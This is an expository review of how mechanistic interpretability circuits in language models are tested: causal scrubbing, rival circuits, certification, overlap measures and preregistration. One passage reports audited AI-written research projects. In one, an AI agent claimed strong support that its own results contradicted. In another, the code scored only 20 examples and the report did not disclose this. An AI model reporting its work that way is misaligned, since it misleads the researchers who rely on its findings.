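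An explanation of a mechanism should also predict where the model will fail. If GPT-2 small finds the right name by discarding the repeated one, then repeating both names should cause errors. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding a sentence that mentions the recipient again. In one prompt, David and Elizabeth are working at a school, David has a good day, and the model must name the person to whom Elizabeth gives a bone. The model ranked the wrong name above the right one on 23.4% of such prompts, compared with 0.7% without the extra mention. This supports the idea that the model relies on repetition, but the prediction would be the same whichever heads detect it. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that someone could have found these prompts by trial and error, without knowing the circuit.

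### Noise, and wrong explanations that pass

Some researchers worried from the start that causal scrubbing is too strict. Part of what a network does is noise, and a test that required an exact match would require explaining the noise too. Even a network with random weights, which does nothing interesting, would need a full explanation. The causal scrubbing team accepted this point, and mainly for this reason they compare average performance rather than the whole distribution of outputs. That works for explaining why a model usually succeeds, but predicting its failures may require explaining some of the noise.

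The requirement of exact equality is harder to defend. Causal scrubbing swaps activations only between inputs on which a step has exactly the same value. If a component tracks a continuous quantity, there may be no two inputs with the same value, even though 0.71 and 0.72 would be close enough. Matching inputs may also be missing for rare combinations, such as a given name at three particular positions in a text. Redwood Research has experimented with a version that allows approximate swaps, but says that conceptual problems remain.

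Strictness alone can't explain the low scores, because some explanations do well. One researcher reported that the explanation of modular addition held up well under causal scrubbing, and it also passed the four axioms under the more forgiving rounding rule. Explanations of small networks with exact algorithms can therefore meet these standards. For language models, low scores could mean that the explanations are wrong or that the networks are too messy for any short explanation. Researchers could test how much noise can lower the scores by planting a circuit in a model, adding realistic noise, and applying causal scrubbing to a correct explanation of the circuit.

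Wrong explanations can also pass. Redwood Research gives an example based on the negative heads in the indirect-object circuit. A model may have a useful rule of thumb and other components that suppress it where it doesn't apply. On a dataset where the rule always applies, those components only lower performance. An explanation that ignores them makes the scrubbed model perform better, which can hide other omissions.

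Random swaps can also help performance by breaking up correlations. If two components add the same noise, each with a variance of 1, their sum has a variance of 4. If the explanation omits the link between them, causal scrubbing draws their activations from different inputs, and that variance falls to 2. The scrubbed model then has less noise than the real one, so the faulty explanation gets a higher score. Redwood Research suggests letting an adversary make the explanation more specific in whatever way changes the score most. Here the adversary would add the missing link, and the score would drop.

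Swaps cannot distinguish between two properties that always occur together in the data. For example, on the opposite-gender pronoun prompts, causal scrubbing permits the same swaps whether a component is described as tracking the first person's gender or the second's, so both explanations get the same score.

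## Checking whether a different circuit would pass as well

Several different circuits can pass the same tests equally well, just as two descriptions of a single component can. This problem is called non-identifiability, and a researcher who stops searching after finding one circuit that passes won't notice it.

### Counting every circuit in a small network

A language model has too many circuits to test them all, so *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) uses networks small enough to search completely. The main example is a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output, trained to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of the two inputs is 1.

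The team ran every possible subset of neurons and connections as a network of its own, with everything else deleted. It found 85 circuits that made no mistakes on the validation data. The team then looked for ways to interpret each circuit as a set of logic gates, such as AND and OR, with one gate per neuron. An interpretation passed if each neuron's activations separated cleanly into the 0s and 1s that its gate should output. The 85 circuits had an average of 535.8 valid interpretations each, or 45,543 in total. (A diagram in the same work gives 25 and doesn't explain the difference.)

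One neuron can have more than one interpretation. Suppose a neuron adds two binary inputs, A and B, so its activation is 0, 1 or 2. The neuron computes OR if any activation above 0.5 counts as "on", and AND if only activations above 1.5 do. Both interpretations fit the activations perfectly, and when several neurons are ambiguous in this way, the possible combinations multiply.

Méloux and colleagues also started from an algorithm and searched for it in the network. XOR can be computed as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A". The team tested two candidate algorithms with interchange interventions and found 159 ways of placing their intermediate steps in the network that gave 100% accuracy. These included some for each algorithm, so even this stricter test did not determine which algorithm the network uses or where.

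The problem grew with the size of the network. The median number of circuit interpretations was 38 with two neurons per hidden layer and 910,000 with five, although for the larger size the team counted only circuits that left out more than 30% of the network. Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number, at least up to four gates, so networks with less spare capacity may be easier to explain uniquely. But in a larger network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone still contained 3,209 valid circuits.

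These counts overstate the number of truly rival explanations. The whole XOR network is one of the 85 perfect circuits, and a circuit with one harmless extra connection counts as a separate one. The 85 circuits also only had to pass a sufficiency test. Still, two incompatible explanations are enough to show that the test can't distinguish between them, and Méloux and colleagues found far more than two.

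### Trying to separate the rivals

A small project in 2026 repeated the XOR experiment with two neurons per hidden layer to see whether further tests could distinguish between circuits that performed equally well. It again found several perfect circuits, many of which were not contained in one another. Adding noise to the inputs or moving them far outside the normal range (such as replacing a 1 with a 10) did not distinguish the two best candidates. In a second network, trained with almost no noise, the circuits differed more, but one performed better on noisy inputs and another on extreme inputs.

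The researchers then intervened on individual neurons. If a circuit is a good explanation, changing a neuron in it should affect the circuit and the full network in the same way. With activations from the normal range, one candidate followed the full network slightly more closely than the other. With extreme activations, most circuits passed, probably because these neurons' outputs level off, so further changes make no difference. Changing neurons outside the circuit had little effect at normal values but made every candidate fail at extreme ones. The interventions favoured one circuit, but the researchers did not consider the gap large enough to be decisive.

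Most of these tests did not separate the two candidate circuits because both passed or both failed. It is more efficient to find an input or intervention for which the circuits predict different results before running the full network.

### Two circuits in GPT-2 with little in common

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched for rivals in a real language model. They trained a mask on the edges of GPT-2 for indirect object identification, then trained another with a penalty for reusing edges from the first. The second search minimised

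task loss + a × size + b × completeness loss + c × edges shared with the earlier circuit

where a, b and c set the weight of each term, and the completeness loss rewards circuits whose removal breaks the behaviour.

| | Circuit A | Circuit B |
|---|---|---|
| Edges | 1,158 | 1,289 |
| Accuracy with all other edges set to zero | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy of the model without these edges | 46.2% | 45.8% |

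Accuracy here means giving the correct name a higher probability than the other name, so guessing would score 50%. The circuits share 96 of the 2,351 edges that appear in at least one of them, an overlap of 4.1%. Two random sets of these sizes would share about 46 of GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges, so A and B share about twice as many as expected by chance, although Chen and colleagues call the overlap close to chance. The overlap is still very small for two supposed explanations of the same behaviour.

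Chen and colleagues conclude that several mechanisms support the task side by side in the normal model, unlike backup heads, which take over only after an ablation. They also report a set of 20 good circuits whose common core shrinks as the set grows. They report a circuit of only three edges as well, and none of those edges is indispensable, because a search that excludes any one of them still finds good circuits.

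The table gives a reason to doubt that the mechanisms work in parallel. Removing circuit A leaves 1,193 of circuit B's 1,289 edges in place, yet the model's accuracy falls to chance. If B were an independent route in the normal model, the model should still choose the right name. Both circuits may depend on the 96 edges they share, or B may work only when the rest of the network is inactive. In the second case, the mask training partly created B's behaviour, as it did on the nonsense task.

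Removing only the 1,062 edges that are in A but not in B would help distinguish these possibilities. If the model's accuracy recovered, the shared edges would be the likely cause of the failure. If accuracy stayed at chance, B could not be doing the task alone in the full model.

Whatever the answer, the result is a problem for anyone who reports a single circuit found by this method. Circuit A is small and perfectly accurate, and removing it breaks the behaviour, but these properties did not rule out circuit B.

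### Circuits from new samples of prompts

Repeating the same search on new prompts can also produce rival circuits. In a separate 2025 study, Méloux and colleagues treated a circuit as a statistical estimate that varies from sample to sample. According to *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026), the study found that the circuits chosen by EAP-IG, the gradient method that averages over several points, changed markedly even when the prompts were only paraphrased. The animacy circuits were much more stable, but all their discovery sets used the same sentence template.

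*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* examined whether such differences matter. It used a copying task in which the model reads five words, a target word, ten unrelated words and the same five words again, and should then produce the target. Four conditions each drew words from a different frequency band in the training data, and a fifth, the control, mixed the bands. Three samples per condition in each of five Pythia models gave 75 circuits. Each circuit outperformed 100 random circuits of the same size.

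Two circuits from the same frequency band overlapped by about 0.80 on average in the smallest model but only 0.39 in the largest. The overlap between circuits from different bands was slightly lower, by 0.01 to 0.03. A researcher who compared only the lists of edges might conclude that the model copies rare and common words by different mechanisms.

The functional tests contradict that. When the edges specific to one band were added to the edges common to all five conditions, they helped on other bands 81–97% as much as on their own. In the four larger models, the edges chosen under at least three of the five conditions did almost as well as the full circuits. The edges chosen under all five did much worse, and in the largest model they kept only 14% of the full circuit's accuracy. This is probably because the network has several interchangeable routes and ACDC, which cuts one edge at a time,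 keeps a different one on each run. Keeping only the edges chosen under all five conditions then removes all of these routes.

The study also checked that its tests could detect a real difference. It trained small networks to either copy from the prompt or recall a memorised answer, depending on the prompt's first token. In six of the networks, direct ablation confirmed that the two rules relied on different parts. Circuits for the two rules had an overlap of 0.21, and the edges specific to one rule did not help with the other.

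The evidence in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* doesn't establish its claim that its structurally different circuits implement the same computation. In the four larger models, pairs of circuits were both right or both wrong on 78–93% of prompts. But their average accuracies were 88–96%, and circuits that accurate would agree on 79–92% of prompts even if their errors were unrelated. The agreement rates therefore give no sign that the circuits fail on the same prompts, although they do succeed on many of the same ones. Someone who wants to predict the model's mistakes can't assume that the circuits are interchangeable.

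Circuits that differ this much are not always interchangeable. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compared circuits for different versions of the same task and found average overlaps of 0.30 to 0.66, a similar range. In some pairs, each circuit failed on the other's prompts. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a circuit found on one version of an entity-binding task was 39% faithful on another version, while that version's own circuit was 93% faithful. The overlap between those two circuits was 0.46, higher than the overlap between the interchangeable circuits in the largest Pythia model. A researcher therefore has to run each circuit on the other's prompts to find out whether the two are interchangeable.

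### What a certified circuit guarantees

Anani and colleagues turned repeated sampling into a formal guarantee. Their method works with any algorithm that selects components from a set of examples:

1. Delete each example with a fixed probability p, such as 60%, and run the selection algorithm on the rest.
2. Repeat this 1,000 times and count how often the algorithm selects each component.
3. Keep a component if the algorithm selects it in more than a share τ of runs, such as 95%, after allowing for sampling error. Rule it out if the algorithm omits it that often. Treat all other components as undecided and leave them out of the circuit.

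The guarantee covers a limited number of edits to the set of examples, where an edit adds, removes or replaces one example. The number of edits is

r = log(1.5 − τ) ÷ log p, rounded down

With τ = 0.95 and p = 0.6, r is 1, so the guarantee covers the replacement of one example. The 60% of runs that delete that example give the same result as before. The share of runs that select a component can therefore fall by at most 40 percentage points, from 95% to 55%, which is still a majority. Two replacements could lower the share by 64 points, to 31%.

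A larger guarantee requires deleting more data. With p = 0.99, r rises to 59, the largest value Anani and colleagues report, but each run then uses only about 1% of the examples.

Anani and colleagues say that these edits leave the certified circuit unchanged, but the calculation supports only the weaker claim that each component keeps its majority. Suppose the algorithm selects a component unless one particular example is present. On a set without that example, it selects the component every time. After the example is added, it selects the component only 60% of the time, and a new certification with τ = 0.95 would leave the component undecided.

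The reported gains are large. On indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, the certified circuit matched EAP-IG's 100% accuracy with 58% fewer edges, and on the greater-than task it needed 75% fewer. On a harder version of the indirect-object task, with prompts from a different distribution, the certified circuit reached 91% accuracy, compared with 85% for EAP-IG. For an image classifier, certification raised circuit accuracy from 83% to 95% on ordinary photographs and from 60% to 94% on difficult ones.

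The circuit got 94% of the difficult photographs right, while the full model got only 7%. This is a concern for anyone who wants to explain the classifier, because the circuit is not reproducing the model's behaviour. The team tested each circuit only on images of its own class, so a crocodile circuit could score well by favouring "crocodile" for every image. For the language tasks, the team tuned p and τ for each task and reported the best configuration. The reductions in size would be more convincing if the team had measured them on prompts it hadn't used to choose that configuration.

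### Why a stable circuit can still be wrong

Resampling reveals variance, which is how much an estimate changes between samples, but not bias, which is an error that every sample repeats. For example, an algorithm that returned the same 20 heads for every task would be perfectly stable and could be certified for any number of edits.

Real methods have biases of this kind. On every sample of similar prompts, edge attribution patching will miss edges whose effects have levelled off, and zero ablation will produce the same artefacts.

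Stability does rule out lucky prompts as an explanation for a good score. To look for bias, the researcher has to change something that all the samples share, such as the template, the ablation or the selection algorithm. When *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* repeated its search with EAP-IG in place of ACDC, circuits of the same size had an overlap of only 0.28 to 0.60 with the originals and were much less accurate. But like the originals, the new circuits did about as well on other frequency bands as on their own, so that result did not depend on ACDC.

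### Measuring overlap

Researchers usually report stability as an overlap score, and small technical choices can change it completely. Sheng and Fu trained transformers to predict the next step of short logical proofs written in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. They compared circuits from a dense model with circuits from one in which 75% of the weights were zero.

Sheng and Fu first ranked the attention heads by how many of the circuit's connections involved them and compared the top ten in each model. The average overlap was 0.67, equivalent to sharing eight heads out of ten. But many heads were tied, and the software broke ties by the heads' order in the network, which favours the same heads in both models. When they broke the ties at random, without changing the circuits, the overlap fell to 0.03, or about half a head in ten.

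Comparing groups of connections instead of heads gave an overlap of 0.16, the same as random selection. In a further analysis that scored individual weights and had no ties at the cut-off, the overlap between heads was 0.006, again about the level of chance.

A high overlap between circuits can be misleading without a baseline. When Sheng and Fu repeated the extraction on a single model, the circuits' groups of connections overlapped by 0.78 to 0.80. Random selections of the same size overlapped by 0.75 to 0.77, because the circuits covered most of the available groups.

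The measured overlap between circuits also depends on the size of their components. Li and Subramani compared circuits for different tasks within the same model. In the Gemma 2 models, EAP-IG circuits made of heads and MLP layers had overlaps of 0.62 to 1.00, and the circuits for Boolean logic and indirect objects were identical. Circuits made of neurons had overlaps of at most 0.19, except between two tasks from the same benchmark. A model can therefore seem to use nearly the same heads and layers for every task but different neurons for each. This can happen if each MLP layer takes part in many tasks through different neurons.

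Overlap is especially hard to interpret between separately trained models. Reordering the heads within a layer leaves a transformer's output unchanged, so two models could run the same algorithm in differently numbered heads and have no overlap. Sheng and Fu recommend that researchers state how they extracted and scored the circuit, how they broke ties, at what level they compared circuits, and what a random baseline scores.

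### What a single circuit can support

Researchers disagree about how much of this matters, mostly because they want different things from an explanation.

One position is that a behaviour should have a unique explanation. If a circuit is meant to describe how the model really computes its answer, two incompatible circuits can't both be right. On this view, a researcher who has found one circuit has only a candidate, and still needs to search for rivals and rule them out. Choosing the smallest circuit is a poor substitute for that search. Méloux and colleagues question dismissing an entirely different explanation because it has one more node. They suggest stricter criteria that require an explanation to account for all of the network's internal states and to justify causally whatever it leaves out. They also concede that uniqueness may be unattainable, citing physics, where two formulations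 of classical mechanics make identical predictions.

A more pragmatic position is that any circuit will do if it lets people predict and control the model. Rival circuits then matter only where they differ in something the user needs. If the aim is to stop GPT-2 from choosing the right name, circuits A and B are both adequate on the prompts Chen and colleagues tested, because removing either one reduces the model to guessing. Removing A might cause different side effects from removing B, so someone choosing between them would need to measure those effects. On this view, a single circuit is worth reporting if the researcher states which predictions and interventions it supports, but that does not justify calling it *the* mechanism.

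The remaining option is to make the claim about the family of circuits that pass. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* describes discovery algorithms as drawing samples from such a family. It recommends running at least three extractions, or five for models with a billion parameters or more, and keeping the edges that most of them select. Because a single circuit is only one sample, a researcher can't attach much meaning to any particular edge in it. The components that the samples share can still be informative. In the copying task, the previous-token and induction heads that do the copying were almost always in the shared core.

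For most published circuits, the claim about the family seems the easiest to defend, because it does not depend on which edges one run kept. But voting works only if the circuits are variants of one another. A vote over circuits that Chen and colleagues had trained not to overlap would keep few edges, and those few might not perform the task. The researcher then has to report the alternatives separately, along with any tests that failed to distinguish them.

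## Fixing the claim in advance and testing it on new data

Researchers who have found a circuit, compared it with baselines and searched for rivals have usually seen dozens of results, any of which may have shaped their claim. To confirm the claim, they have to stop changing it, write down what would count as a failure, and then run a test whose outcome nobody has seen.

### What makes a test independent

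A test is independent if its result played no part in choosing the circuit. Researchers can make a test more independent by using unseen data, a different kind of evidence or a different team, and each protects against different errors.

Testing a circuit on unseen prompts guards against a chance fit to the discovery set, but it doesn't catch errors that the old and new prompts share. This is why the pronoun circuits seemed correct until someone tested them on prompts with two names of the same gender.

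Checking a claim with a different kind of evidence protects against artefacts of the original method. Wang and colleagues checked two of their Induction Heads on random tokens without ablating anything, so an ablation artefact can't explain that result. By contrast, two search algorithms that both rely on resample ablation may agree because they make the same mistake.

A different team has less reason to want the circuit to pass. If it writes its own prompts and code from the published description, it has to make its own decisions wherever that description is vague, so it learns whether the result depends on details the first team didn't mention. Rerunning the original code on the original prompts shows only whether the code produces the published numbers.

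Passing even an independent test is weak evidence for a circuit if a wrong circuit would probably pass too. Suppose a researcher gives a circuit a 30% chance of being right and expects a right circuit to pass the test 90% of the time. If wrong circuits pass 80% of the time, a pass raises the circuit's chance of being right to only about 33% (0.27 ÷ 0.83). If wrong circuits pass 5% of the time, a pass raises it to about 89% (0.27 ÷ 0.305). Training a mask to recover the logit difference and then scoring it on more prompts of the same kind is close to the first case. Nobody knows how often wrong circuits pass in general, but running circuits found for nonsense tasks through the same test gives a rough estimate.

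### An early prediction from the indirect-object circuit

Wang and colleagues predicted from their explanation that a distractor sentence repeating the recipient's name, such as "Mary had a good day", would cause errors. As a control, they inserted the same sentences with the giver's name, John, instead.

| Prompts | Average logit difference | Probability of the right name | Wrong name ranked above the right one |
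|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | 49% | 0.7% |
| Recipient mentioned again | 1.23 | 36% | 23.4% |
| Giver mentioned again | 3.64 | 59% | 0.4% |

The control rules out the possibility that any extra sentence would have disrupted the model's predictions. The result also counts against explanations in which repetition doesn't matter, such as the model identifying the giver from the grammar.

The size of the effect fits the three-step procedure less well. Taken literally, the procedure discards both names and has nothing left to output, so the model should be wrong about half the time. It was wrong less than a quarter of the time, and a third of the logit difference remained, so the model must have some other way of telling the names apart on these prompts.

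The result provides even less evidence about the 26 heads. A much simpler hypothesis, that the model tends to output whichever name has appeared less often, predicts the direction of every change in the table. Mary and John appear 1 and 2 times in the original prompts, 2 and 2 times with the distractor, and 1 and 3 times in the control. Someone who had never looked inside the model could therefore have found these prompts, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge.

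In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) recommend stating the operation a component performs and deriving predictions that competing accounts don't share. In their example from neuroscience, neurons in both halves of a mouse's motor cortex are active while the animal waits to make a planned movement. Each half might sustain this activity alone, the two might hold redundant copies, or each might depend on the other. After experimenters briefly silenced one half, its activity soon recovered, but after they silenced both, activity did not recover before the waiting period ended. These results suggested that the halves are partly redundant and that either can restore the other.

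A similar test is possible for the distractor prompts. Wang and colleagues noticed that the S-Inhibition Heads, which steer the model away from the repeated name, also attend to the second mention of the recipient. They did not explain why. If that attention causes the errors, blocking it should remove many of them, but blocking the same heads' attention to an unimportant word should not. Someone who knew only that repetition matters would have no reason to predict this.

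### Registering a prediction before the data exist

Preregistration means writing down the prediction and the rule for judging it before collecting the data. Bugaud, in *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, builds a procedure around it called Predict-Intervene-Validate:

1. Derive a prediction from the mechanism, register it, and only then generate the data that will test it.
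2. Intervene on the mechanism, with controls, and check how the effect changes with the strength of the intervention.
3. Apply the claim outside the original conditions without readjusting any settings.

Bugaud tried this on Elman networks, simple recurrent networks that read a sequence one step at a time and carry a memory forward. The mechanism concerned parts of the network's internal state that do not vary with the input. On 300 new networks, the registered prediction reached an AUROC of 0.97, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. At the cut-off chosen in advance, 97.8% of the positive predictions were correct, and they identified 92.0% of the positive cases. Altering the weights broke the mechanism in all 393 attempts, and the claim held in all 160 cases at 12.5 times the original scale.

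Thirteen of the 15 candidate hypotheses failed their registered thresholds. Reporting these failures makes the successes more credible, because it shows that the thresholds were hard to meet and how many ideas Bugaud tried. Readers need that count to judge how likely the successes were to be due to chance.

The demonstration used small recurrent networks, and the procedure is for claims about populations of models. Bugaud could test such a claim by training 300 more networks. A claim about a circuit in GPT-2 small concerns one network, so researchers can test it on new prompts but not on new networks. Training similar models from scratch would instead test whether models of this kind tend to develop the circuit.

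A registration also needs a trustworthy date. *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* (2026), a study of networks of language models, stored each prediction in a file with a timestamp and a hash, a short code that changes if anyone edits the file. The paper describes these as local records, not entries in a third-party registry. A hash doesn't stop a researcher from writing ten files with different predictions and publishing only the one that came true. A public registry that displays every entry would make the other nine visible.

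Registration does not prevent every adjustment. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) proposed it for machine learning partly because researchers unintentionally reuse test data. When the team tried it with participants, some of the problems that cause overfitting still appeared, even though the team had explained the protocol and walked participants through it, according to *Exploring pre-registration for predictive modeling* (2023), a blog post about the project. The post concludes that fixing some parts of the analysis in advance is not necessarily enough.

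### What audits of the field have found

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, audited ten interpretability papers for identification assumptions, the conditions under which a result supports a causal claim. One such condition is that patching doesn't switch on a pathway that is dormant in normal runs. None of the papers had a section on these assumptions, although six discussed them in part. None contained what Lin and Liu counted as a falsifiability test. Five offered a score such as faithfulness as causal support without separating the score from the assumptions.

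Lin and Liu chose the ten papers deliberately and only one person coded them, so the counts cannot be used to estimate how common the problem is. Some of the coding is also debatable. For example, they record no falsifiability test for Wang and colleagues, whose greedy search contradicted the claim of completeness.

A follow-up with 30 papers and two coders again found no dedicated section. But the coders read only titles, abstracts and basic details such as the venue, so they couldn't have seen such a section. They also agreed on how fully the assumptions were disclosed for only 57% of the papers. The audit of ten is better evidence, and it supports the modest conclusion that well-known circuit research often doesn't state the assumptions its claims depend on.

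In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) built an AI agent that reads a project's report, runs its code, attempts a replication and tests whether the findings carry over to new models or data. They applied it to 30 interpretability projects. People wrote ten of these, and AI agents produced the other 20, half as replications of known results and half in answer to open questions.

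More than 90% of the projects had at least one reproducibility failure, and 80% had at least one failure of coherence, such as a conclusion that the results didn't support. The human reviewers found 87 problems. The agent found 67 of these and another 51 that the reviewers had missed. When the agent didn't have access to the code, its agreement with the reviewers dropped from above 80% to about 45%.

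One AI-written replication of the indirect-object circuit concluded that the evidence "strongly supports" the hypothesis, even though its own circuit retained −4.2% of the logit difference, meaning that it slightly favoured the wrong name. Bai and colleagues suspect that the AI had memorised the published conclusion. In another AI-written project, about completing acronyms, the code scored the circuit on only the first 20 examples. The reported score was 0.66, while the full dataset gave a better score of 0.72. Because the report didn't mention that it used only 20 examples, readers couldn't tell that the score depended on the choice of examples.

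The headline rates overstate how much research is wrong. Many failures were missing packages or mismatched array sizes, some of which the AI researchers fixed a few steps later. A check counted as failed if any of three runs failed it, and a project counted toward the rates if it failed one check. Two-thirds of the projects came from AI agents, so the rates are weak evidence about published work by people. Each project had only one human reviewer, who was also one of the study's authors.

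Rerunning the code can't settle a disagreement between two careful teams. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two peer-reviewed papers that reached contradictory conclusions about the same mechanism. A third team later found that both were partly right, but that their methods had made the results impossible to compare. Lan and colleagues argue that the field has no widely accepted standards for auditing experiments. They propose a shared platform for replications, criticisms and negative results, which now tend to get lost in chat servers and private messages. They would also record which experiments and assumptions each claim depends on, so that readers can see which claims are affected when one of these fails.

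If the two teams had agreed beforehand on an experiment for which their explanations predicted different results, they might have discovered before publishing that their methods didn't match. A single team can also use a registration this way, by listing the rival explanations and the result each one predicts.

### A registration for the indirect-object task

Wang and colleagues used the same 15 templates to find their circuit and to test it. They could instead have searched on ten templates, fixed the circuit, and registered a test on the other five. Testing the published 26 heads now requires new templates, because all 15 influenced that circuit.

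The choice of which five templates to hold out matters because several are nearly identical. Two describe an argument, after which one person "said to" the other. A random draw would split these two between the discovery and held-out sets 48% of the time, and the held-out one would then hardly be new. The registration below holds out both argument templates, both templates that begin with "When", and the one that begins with the place. The ten left for discovery all describe giving, so the argument templates test whether the circuit works on sentences that don't.

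| Item | Registered entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The listed heads, with all MLPs left intact, are enough to choose between the two names. |
| Circuit | A file listing each head and the token positions where it acts, with the file's hash |
| Discovery data | Ten templates and 50 of the 100 names |
| Held-out data | Five templates and the other 50 names, with 1,000 prompts per template, half in each name order |
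| Validity check | The full model must favour the right name on 95% of a template's prompts. Otherwise the template is unscorable. |
| Ablation | Mean ablation of every head outside the circuit, and of the circuit's heads at all other positions, using 100 ABC prompts per template |
| Metric | The circuit's average logit difference as a share of the full model's, for each template |
| Pass | The 95% confidence interval lies wholly between 80% and 120% on all five templates. |
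| Fail | The interval lies wholly outside that range on at least one template. |
| Rivals | The 13-head circuit, and a route that bypasses the S-Inhibition Heads |
| Permitted tests | One run of the main test and one for each rival. Everything else counts as exploratory. |

Any other result is inconclusive. *Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?* (2026), a preregistered study of learned features in Google's Gemma models, also reached its verdicts by comparing each confidence interval with a threshold fixed in advance. For one of its experiments, *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) also wrote the wording for all three possible outcomes before running it, which removes the temptation to describe a narrow failure as a partial success.

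Each rival explanation needs a test where its prediction differs from the claim's. The 13-head circuit leaves out the backup heads, so the researcher removes the three Name Movers from the full model and from both circuits on the held-out templates. The registered prediction is that the larger circuit will differ from the full model by no more than 20% of the original logit difference, and that the smaller one will differ by more. To test the second rival, the researcher adds the distractor sentences and blocks the S-Inhibition Heads' attention to the repeated recipient. The prediction is that blocking this attention will cut the error rate by at least half. If the errors instead come from a route that bypasses those heads, the error rate should barely change.

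The number of prompts comes from a calculation. The full model's logit difference has a standard deviation of about 40% across prompts. If the circuit's logit difference varies as much, and the full model's average is treated as known, 200 prompts give a confidence interval of about ±5.5 percentage points. A circuit that truly recovers 87% on every template would need to score at least 85.5% on each of the five to pass, which would happen only about 16% of the time. With 1,000 prompts, the interval shrinks to ±2.5 points, and the same circuit would almost always pass.

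The researcher also has to fix the number of prompts in advance, because checking the score repeatedly and stopping when it looks good lets too many explanations pass. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) gives intervals that remain valid however often the researcher checks the score, but they can be wider. For a score between 0 and 1 measured on 2,000 prompts, a simple 95% interval is ±0.03 if the number of prompts is fixed in advance and ±0.07 if the researcher may stop at any time. A more complicated interval that adapts to the variation in the data was only about ±0.005 on indirect-object circuits in GPT-2 small.

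A lenient test can still give a precise score. In Asiaee's experiment, a circuit of three Name Movers recovered 96.4% of the behaviour, and one with 13 heads recovered 97.2%. Both easily passed a 90% mark. The test was lenient because Asiaee restored the heads' original activations in a corrupted run, and those of the Name Movers already contain the results of the earlier steps. Asiaee also counted any score above 100% as 100%. Asiaee says that the method certifies the estimate, but not that the explanation captures the causal structure.

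A researcher who requires a circuit to pass on all five templates doesn't need to correct for multiple tests, because each extra requirement makes passing harder. But if the researcher tests several circuits and reports the best one, the intervals must be wider. Asiaee suggests the Bonferroni correction as one option, which for five circuits would mean using a 99% interval for each instead of a 95% one.

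Five templates are still a small sample of the ways to write such a sentence, no matter how many prompts each one produces. If the circuit failed on 45% of all suitable templates, it would pass five randomly chosen ones about 5% of the time (0.55^5). The five here were chosen to differ from the discovery set, not at random. Passing would be good evidence that the claim holds for these kinds of sentence and weaker evidence that it holds for others.

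### Whether registration stifles exploration

Wang and colleagues found the backup heads because they followed up a surprising result, and no registered plan would have included them. If researchers had to register every experiment, they would probably find fewer circuits. Lan and colleagues want more standards, but they agree that a free-form start was right while the field was young and nobody knew what good practice looked like.

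The registration above does not restrict any of that. It begins after the search, and the researcher can try any threshold, ablation or idea on the ten discovery templates. The researcher cannot use the other five templates during the search, or change the claim after scoring them.

A paper can also report exploratory and registered work together. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026), a study of how language models represent intermediate values, labels each analysis as preregistered, post hoc with an interpretation rule written beforehand, exploratory, or a pilot. Readers can then use the exploratory results for ideas without mistaking them for tests. The study lists one registered gain of 6.4 percentage points, which fell short of its 8.25-point threshold, as unclear.

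Fixed thresholds may even help exploration. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026), a study of small transformers, set numerical thresholds before each analysis. It credits them with three of its most useful results, because missing a threshold was a definite failure that the researchers had to explain. One result was that a gradient-based estimate of patching effects ran opposite to the measured effects late in training. This is one project's account of its own work, and nobody knows what it would have found without the thresholds. But a vaguer standard could have let the researchers explain the mismatch away.

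In some early research, there is nothing to register yet. A first look at a new model may be worth publishing as a list of observations, provided the researchers don't call them a confirmed circuit. Lin and Liu also worry that authors will fill in required sections mechanically. This is harder to do if the registration includes a target score that the circuit could miss. Researchers can still choose a target that almost any circuit would reach, so reviewers should ask what score a wrong circuit would get.

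### When the frozen circuit fails

Researchers should first report a failure under the rules that applied when the test ran. *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (2026), a study of why merged models break down, kept every version of its plan. After one experiment, it revised the hypotheses and pass criteria for later experiments but left the earlier verdict unchanged. Of its 14 registered predictions, seven held, four failed and three had mixed results.

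The researcher should then check whether the test itself worked, using only the validity checks in the registration. If the full model couldn't do the task on one template, that template can't be used to judge the circuit. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026), a study of which rules survive a model's training, kept unscorable results in a separate category and never converted them to passes or failures. If the researcher thinks of a reason to exclude a template only after the circuit has failed on it, that reason belongs in the discussion and the verdict stays the same.

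After that, the researcher can investigate freely. Suppose the circuit passes on the three held-out templates about giving and fails on both argument templates. It may handle only sentences about giving, with other heads involved when somebody speaks. The researcher got this idea from the failure, so the same five templates can't confirm it. In the next registration, the researcher should predict that the circuit will pass on new templates about giving and fail on new ones with verbs such as "said" or "wrote". If it also fails on the new giving templates, the narrower claim is wrong too.

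If the circuit does well on the ten discovery templates but fails on all the held-out ones, the search probably fitted incidental features of those ten. Adding heads until the held-out score recovers would repeat the mistake with 15 templates. It would be better to check whether the selection method finds the same heads on different subsets of the templates.

A further test needs data that nobody has used, so it helps to set some aside at the start. *Natural Ungrokking* trained extra models for a later replication and left them unexamined. A circuit study can do the same with a second held-out set of templates, preferably written by someone outside the project. The final report should also list every round of testing, because repeated attempts make it more likely that one will succeed by chance.
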